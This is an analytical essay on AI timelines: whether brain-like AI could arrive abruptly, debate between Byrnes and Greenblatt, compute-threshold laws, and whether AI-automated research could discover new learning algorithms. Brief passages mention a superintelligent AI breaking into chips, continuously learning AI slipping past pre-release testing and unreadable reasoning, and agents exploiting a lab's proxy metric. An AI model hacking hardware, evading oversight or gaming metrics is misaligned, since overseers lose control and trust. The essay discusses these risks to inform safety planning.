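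Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts with random connections. The design has to fit in the human genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets, which had no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found.

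If Byrnes is right, most narrow engineering is a workaround. He thinks no one, human or AI, will have to adapt AI to each new industry. An economist might expect people to do that work, and an AI researcher might expect AI to do it soon. But a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot within a few hours, without anyone developing a new kind of brain first.

The cortex proves that a general learning algorithm exists, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple. The genome's roughly three billion letters fit into 750 megabytes, and only part of the genome concerns the brain. That is very little information for a mind, but the code to train a language model takes only a few thousand lines, so an algorithm could be much more complicated than that code and still fit easily in the genome. In 2008, Hanson made the related point to Yudkowsky that babies inherit a great deal of information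 about which patterns to look for.

Byrnes guesses, from his view of what the brain computes, that one gaming GPU would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. He defends this view elsewhere. Training would then take a thousandth of the computation that developers were using to train language models in 2022. He also expects developers to spread the work over many chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. If one chip could learn at human speed what a person learns in twenty years, learning it in two weeks would take about 520 chips (20 × 26), which a small company could afford.

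He expects that it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research for brain-like AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is the longest he thinks this stage would take. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes that the same progress with language models takes millions of person-years.

Byrnes attributes the difference to how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early, but it then has to get past what people already know. Brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one of their own, and Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without grammatical text would do the same. He thinks anything that could stop brain-like AI from surpassing people would already have stopped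 it from reaching their level. Once it reached that level, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies. If they got stuck, they could look for the brain's solution in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

In a note added in July 2026, he responds to the idea that any new method will need a long series of small improvements, as language models did. He argues that those improvements come largely from the models' dependence on data and computation, which brain-like AI wouldn't share.

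In Byrnes's scenario, work on language models would save almost nothing, so T would be close to zero. Brain-like AI could still arrive very suddenly, because so little work would be left by the time people noticed it. The length of the earlier, obscure stage matters most. He accepts that language models will help researchers during that stage, but only in the way search engines and software libraries do.

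### What the Riemann hypothesis changes

Byrnes answers the obvious objection that someone would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. He says people have missed simple, valuable ideas before, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He also notes that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize attached, but that this didn't mean the proof had to be complicated.

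In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which the world's best mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years. This supports the idea that there could also be a learning algorithm that experts have missed.

The proof also counts against his low opinion of today's AI, most of which is built on language models. In early 2026 he said that language models struggle more the further a task is from anything people have done, and a proof that nobody had ever written is a long way from existing text. He also admitted that their progress had somewhat exceeded what he would have guessed. He can still point to a harder test, which is to invent all of mathematics from scratch, as people did, without a proof checker to tell them when they were right.

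Byrnes had wondered whether billions of dollars spent on the Riemann hypothesis would have solved it. Companies instead spent far more than that on AI in general, and the proof was a by-product. Researchers might likewise use AI to find a hidden learning algorithm, in which case work on language models would considerably shorten the path to brain-like AI. Unlike a proof, which mathematicians can check on paper, a learning algorithm can only really be tested by training it. But if Byrnes is right about the single gaming GPU, each test would take little compute and a lab could run thousands at once, which would make it more likely that AI will find the algorithm.

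### Would a weaker version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to Byrnes at length. He thinks even a very different method would arrive more gradually than Byrnes expects, and his argument doesn't rely on language models reaching superintelligence.

He first argues that before anyone has the whole algorithm, they will have part of it or a clumsy form of it, which they may combine with language models to get something useful. Another commenter added that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain must be made of many parts that were each worth having. Byrnes replied that an incomplete version would do nothing impressive. He also doubts that anyone could usefully attach the parts to language models, because AI developers already know about the other learning mechanisms in the brain, and the cortex is the part they lack.

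Part of the brain's algorithm might serve a rat very well, but a customer who already has a language model wouldn't pay for it. So evolution's small steps don't show that anyone would notice early versions of brain-like AI. Byrnes's threshold also rises as language models improve, because he counts brain-like AI as impressive only when it does something they can't. A newcomer then has to be more capable to pass, which leaves less work between that point and superintelligence. Better language models alone could shrink the gap he describes to his 30 person-years. By then the world would also have much stronger AI of the ordinary kind, and would be less like the unprepared one he imagines.

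Greenblatt also thinks developers could give a brain-like learner far more human examples to imitate than any person gets, perhaps 10^26 FLOP worth of training on the best data. He thinks this would make it useful sooner and smooth its progress through the human range. Byrnes doubts it would help. He argues that a person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, and a module that made her repeat it would only get in her way. Greenblatt answers that imitation in language models is more than repetition, since training a model on random code also makes it better at many other tasks. He also says that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress, because someone could explain the core of a language model in about thirty pages, yet getting from there to today's models took years.

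His most important reply is about efficiency. He expects the first working version to need perhaps a thousand times more computation than a human lifetime of learning, and he thinks closing that gap will take a while. So he expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will have used a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research.

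The two also read the history of Go differently. Byrnes says AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in computation moved such programs up by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. Getting from a skilled player to a clearly superhuman one, about 5.5 standard deviations, would take roughly 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI that matches top human experts generally, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same climb would take about 38,000 times more computation (10 to the power 5.5/1.2).

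The order of events in Go supports Greenblatt's view. The version that imitated people came first, and the first self-taught programs were inefficient compared with the later KataGo. The speed of progress is more favourable to Byrnes's view, because AlphaGo Zero appeared only a year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But DeepMind knew the exact rules of Go and could generate unlimited practice games, while a brain-like AI would have to learn from a much messier world.

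Greenblatt expects the transition to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade. That overlaps with Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 2 years, though the two aren't measuring exactly the same interval. They disagree more about which hardware the new AI would be developed on. Greenblatt thinks the data centres built for language models would shorten the path, because a lab could immediately run an inefficient early version on them. Byrnes thinks those data centres would matter only after someone had trained the AI on a few chips, when they could run hundreds of millions of copies of it.

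### How long until the next big advance?

Many people who think AI needs a new method conclude that general AI must be far away. Scott Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post of May 2026 on his blog. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. If the last big advance came a years ago, the chance of waiting more than another t years for the next one is

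$$P(\text{wait}>t)=\frac{a}{a+t}$$

This follows from assuming that the present is a random moment between one advance and the next, so that the share of the interval already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a is the time since the last advance, the wait for the next one is longer than t only if that share is smaller than a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t).

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than three years for an equally big advance is 9/12, or 75%. That leaves a 25% chance of one by 2029. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance that big within about five years. The table applies the rule to two other advances on his list of landmarks.

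| Last advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years 4 months | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 years | 19 years 8 months | 59 years |

The answer depends almost entirely on which advance the missing one should resemble, and the formula can't determine that. It also uses no information except age. In 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, it would have given the same 25% chance of an equal advance within three years. The next landmark on Alexander's list came 34 years later. The formula would have given a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this doesn't refute it, but the formula is hard to test because it allows for nearly any outcome.

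A bigger problem is that an advance as important as the transformer may not be the one general AI requires. If only half of such advances would be enough, a 25% chance of one within three years means about a 12% chance of the right one. The chance is lower still if general AI needs two new ideas. A weaker version of Alexander's conclusion holds, because even a 12% chance within three years is too high to ignore.

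He thinks progress may go faster than the rule predicts, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI is starting to help them. Most of the new researchers work on language models, though, so the number looking for other approaches has probably grown less than the total.

He also expects a new method to spread faster than the transformer did. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and he says most of that time went on scaling up, which nobody would have to do again. A lab that believed in a new method in 2030 could give it enough computation for a brain-sized model almost at once. This is probably the strongest reason to think work on language models shortens the path to something else, and it agrees with what Greenblatt says about data centres. It holds only if the method runs well on GPUs and somebody has the data or simulated worlds it needs. It isn't obvious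 that either Sutton's 20-watt learner or a spiking network would run well on GPUs.

Alexander argues that labs won't bother with new methods while scaling language models still works. If it stops working, he expects them to try existing proposals until one succeeds, and progress to continue from where it left off. The history of the transformer doesn't fit this very well. Google only started moving its translation service to an older kind of neural network in 2016, and nobody had reached the limits of that design when Google researchers published the transformer, a better one, a year later. A small group that needs little computation, like the one Byrnes worries about, has even less reason to wait for language models to fail.

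### Rules and safety work tied to large training runs

Several laws place extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of compute. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and 10^26 in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. A gaming GPU can do roughly 10^14 operations a second, so running one for twenty years comes to about 6 × 10^22 operations. If Byrnes is right, a developer could train a human-level AI with about 1/160 of the compute set by the EU threshold.

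If Greenblatt is right that the first version would be a thousand times less efficient, training it would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, even starting from Byrnes's low figure. The EU's rule would cover that, but California's wouldn't. So a compute limit could cover a new method while few people can afford it, as long as legislators set the limit low enough and the law doesn't mention language models. The limit would have to fall over time, because later versions would need less compute.

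Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and groups around the world to be able to train superintelligence once the method is known. He thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where all the big data centres were and what they were running. He thinks researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results are doing some of the most dangerous work, and he sees no realistic way to regulate it. He also worries that campaigns against language models make researchers who want to replace language models seem like allies of AI safety.

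Even on Byrnes's estimates, large data centres would matter after training. If one GPU runs one copy of an AI at human speed, a million copies need a million GPUs. Governments could limit how many copies a developer runs, and companies could make their chips harder to steal or hack. Byrnes isn't optimistic about this either, since a superintelligent AI might break into whatever chips it needed. But better security would be useful whichever kind of AI arrived.

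Much of today's safety work depends on features of language models. Developers read a model's written reasoning, for example, but an AI that doesn't think in text might leave nothing to read. Testing before release also relies on a model's abilities staying fairly fixed, and an AI that learns continuously might work out how to do something dangerous days after testers found that it couldn't. This problem would arise just as much with Sutton's agents, or with a language model that learned on the job, whether or not Byrnes's estimates are right.

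Byrnes thinks researchers have to prepare before brain-like AI looks important, because there may be no time afterwards. He guesses that even a cautious leading group that kept the method secret could slow things down by only a few months. He doesn't expect brain-like AI to help much with its own safety, because by the time it could, building superintelligence would be easier. He studies how the brain produces social instincts such as kindness because he hopes to design rewards that would give an AI similar motives.

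If language models reach superintelligence first, that research may have little practical use, and monitoring and testing language models will have been the right priority. If Greenblatt is right about a new method, there would be time to adapt some of today's techniques, especially if developers combined the method with a language model whose reasoning people could still read. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance assume a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. Someone who gave his view even a 20% chance would have good reason to move some of that effort, starting with work that doesn't depend on the kind of AI, such as secure test environments.

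## Could AI trained for research work find the missing methods itself?

Language models might speed the arrival of a brain-like AI even if it reused none of their weights, text or training environments. If the models became good enough at research to work out the brain-like AI's learning algorithm, the money spent on teaching them to code would have helped pay for the discovery. The saving ratio might then show no saving in data or software but a large one in ideas, which may take the most years.

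The argument is that labs can train a model to write code, which a program can check, and that the model will then use that skill to run experiments, learn to judge which ones are worth running, and finally come up with a way of learning that nobody has thought of. In December 2025 Patel described the hoped-for result as a million copies of "automated Ilya", after Ilya Sutskever. He compared the plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume. People have failed to find this way of learning for most of a century, and he didn't see how copies that learn worse than children would do better.

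### Writing code and running experiments

*When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It is hard to say how much extra research this produces. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents must have at least doubled each researcher's output, though he notes that some colleagues disagree. In a simple model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to some power. If the power is one third, eight times the code gives twice the research (8^(1/3) = 2).

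Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which may overstate its current value. In Surge's experiment, Qwen solved more software problems after training while adding about a quarter as many lines. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review delayed completion.

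There is good evidence that AI can run experiments when someone has said what to test. Favaro and Clark report that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. On CORE-Bench, where a model reruns the code behind a published paper and tries to get the same results, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which Claude also devised and tested its own methods for correcting faults in other models' behaviour, with better results than experienced researchers, although people had chosen the problem.

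### Choosing what to try

The Agora experiment gave agents more freedom. Its 13 agents tried to fill an untrained network from 141 existing models, and nobody assigned them tasks. In each new session, agents could use a shared log to see what the others had tried, and the best method came at the end of a chain of 145 entries. The agents also checked one another's work 165 times and reported no failures.

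But they spent five days mostly refining the same idea. Zhang and colleagues then added displays of neglected directions and told eight of the workers to read them first. Within a day, agents were trying changes to the network's state-space layers. People had to notice that the search had narrowed, which is a large part of what a research director does. Expert reviewers also rejected the papers that agents wrote for CRUX, which suggests that the third step is weaker than the first two.

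### Is AI research going faster?

METR has made the most detailed attempt to measure this, though only at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains the main calculation. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

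METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about the kind of search that would lead to a new learning algorithm.

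By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the lab's AI research, although AI had automated parts of the work. By September AI was making 91.3% of the lab's code changes, according to the Chinese site Huxiu, but only 11.9% of merge requests had needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The other 88.1%, which people quote as the share of changes that still need a human, includes changes that needed only three short comments as well as ones that an engineer largely rewrote, so it doesn't show how much human work is left.

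In November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more impressed. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI systems there help design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs by itself.

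Three of the four Gemini 4 models came out after Argon, so something may have changed between the two statements. Both statements could also be true at the same time. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need a lot of help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. A company also has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and successful in a newspaper interview.

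### Why doubled progress takes much more than doubled labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's estimate would imply about researchers. Measure progress on a logarithmic scale, and let c be the yearly contribution of extra training compute and s the contribution of better methods. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, better methods must arrive k times as fast:

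$$2(c+s)=c+ks,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=2+\frac{c}{s}$$

With equal contributions, k is 3. If methods contribute twice as much as compute, it is 2.5.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling that rate with the same compute takes nine times the labour. She rounds this up to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate the boost to their own work at about twelve times.

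I would not read much into the match between ten and twelve.

The square root is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery would take about five times the labour, and with an exponent of 0.3 it would take 39 times. Staff estimates are weak evidence too. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing, and its use of questions that people find hard to answer accurately. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster.

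### Dating the automated researcher

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They mean the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They took from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, which is about 80% of the way from 1 to 1.9. They then projected forward in several ways.

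| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulation, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point of benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the boost that staff report | Mid-2028 |

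The dates are close together, but the methods share a lot of evidence, most of it from Anthropic. The earliest date also comes from a model whose forecast had just proved wrong. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November at less than 4%. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up means relying on the model's most unusual runs, and Lifland and colleagues say they don't yet know why the model was wrong.

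Their definition compares AI with the best human researchers, who haven't found the algorithm Byrnes has in mind. A lab could replace its whole staff with AI that meets it and still get the same sort of research on language models, only faster.

### Learning methods that computers have found

Computers have already discovered learning methods, mostly through searches much simpler than a language model. In 2020 a Google project called AutoML-Zero began with empty programs and basic mathematical operations, made random changes and kept whatever learned best. On very easy image tasks, it rediscovered small neural networks trained in the usual way, although nobody had programmed the idea of a neural network into the search.

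A related search at Google produced something new in 2023. It started from a standard method for updating weights and ended with Lion, whose rule, leaving out a term that shrinks large weights, is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m+0.1\,g)$$

Here g is the direction that increases the error on the latest examples, m is a running average of past values of g, and η is the step size. Every weight moves up or down by the same amount. Lion's best result was a compute multiplier of 5, on an image model. On language models it was about as good as the usual method or slightly better.

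DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is closer to the last step of the argument. Its researchers, including David Silver, had one network set the learning targets for many game-playing agents, and adjusted that network according to how well the agents did. The resulting rule beat every human-designed rule on a standard set of Atari games and worked on games not used to discover it. Finding the rule still required an existing kind of agent to train and a large supply of games that keep score.

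Language models have joined such searches. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 DeepMind system that uses Gemini to rewrite programs, made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster and shortened the whole training run by 1%. Lion and DiscoRL are real discoveries rather than tuning of this kind, but both change how a network learns within a familiar framework, and Byrnes expects something to replace that framework.

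### A proof is easier to recognise

A much better example of a language model having an idea is the November 2026 method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total length. Computer scientists have had a method since 1995 that takes time proportional to the number of possible links, but it relies on random choices, which the new method avoids. Khanna, Putterman and Song credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra and wrote that their part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

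This counts heavily against Patel's reason for doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra solved a problem that had defeated experts for decades, and evolution produced the human brain, though neither learns from experience as a child does. A model with fixed weights has trouble building on months of its own experiments, but judging by the shared log in Agora, notes can make up for some of that. Patel also argued that automating Ilya doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so the labs must have something else in mind. They could want the income, which pays for research.

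Byrnes's comparison of language models with search engines and software libraries is not much stronger in mathematics. One of his examples in *Foom & Doom 1* is the library PyTorch, which no one credits with the main idea of a paper.

But the three computer scientists could state what they wanted in a sentence before the search began, and could tell by reading the proof whether they had it. There is no such test for a new learning algorithm. Suppose agents propose 1,000 algorithms, one of which is right. A small trial has a 50% chance of passing the right one, because its advantage shows mainly at scale, and a 5% chance of passing each of the others by luck. That leaves about 50 false leads. If each larger trial costs $1 million, the lab spends about $50 million testing them, with an even chance that it has already discarded the right algorithm. If the 999 failures had been faulty proofs,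 a proof checker would have rejected them all for almost nothing. Agents may also learn to exploit weaknesses in the lab's stand-in measure, a problem Huxiu's article raises about architecture research in particular.

### If the search is mostly thinking

Byrnes guesses that brain-like AI is probably 5 to 25 years away. If AI made the people looking for it ten times as productive, and labour and compute mattered equally, as in Cotra's model, the search would go about 3.2 times as fast and take between 19 months and 8 years. If experiments need only a gaming GPU, compute would hardly limit the search, which could then take between 6 months and 2.5 years.

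Byrnes also says he wouldn't much care if language models did make the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. That is reasonable for someone working on the safety of brain-like AI, but the difference between 25 years and 2.5 is central to forecasting when such AI will arrive.

The tenfold figure comes from work on language models at a company with a strong incentive to make AI good at that work. The gain could be much smaller for someone trying to understand the cortex. If the missing clue is in existing neuroscience papers, a model that can read far more of them than a person has an obvious advantage. If finding it requires new measurements of living brains, AI researchers would have to wait for laboratory results, just as human researchers do.
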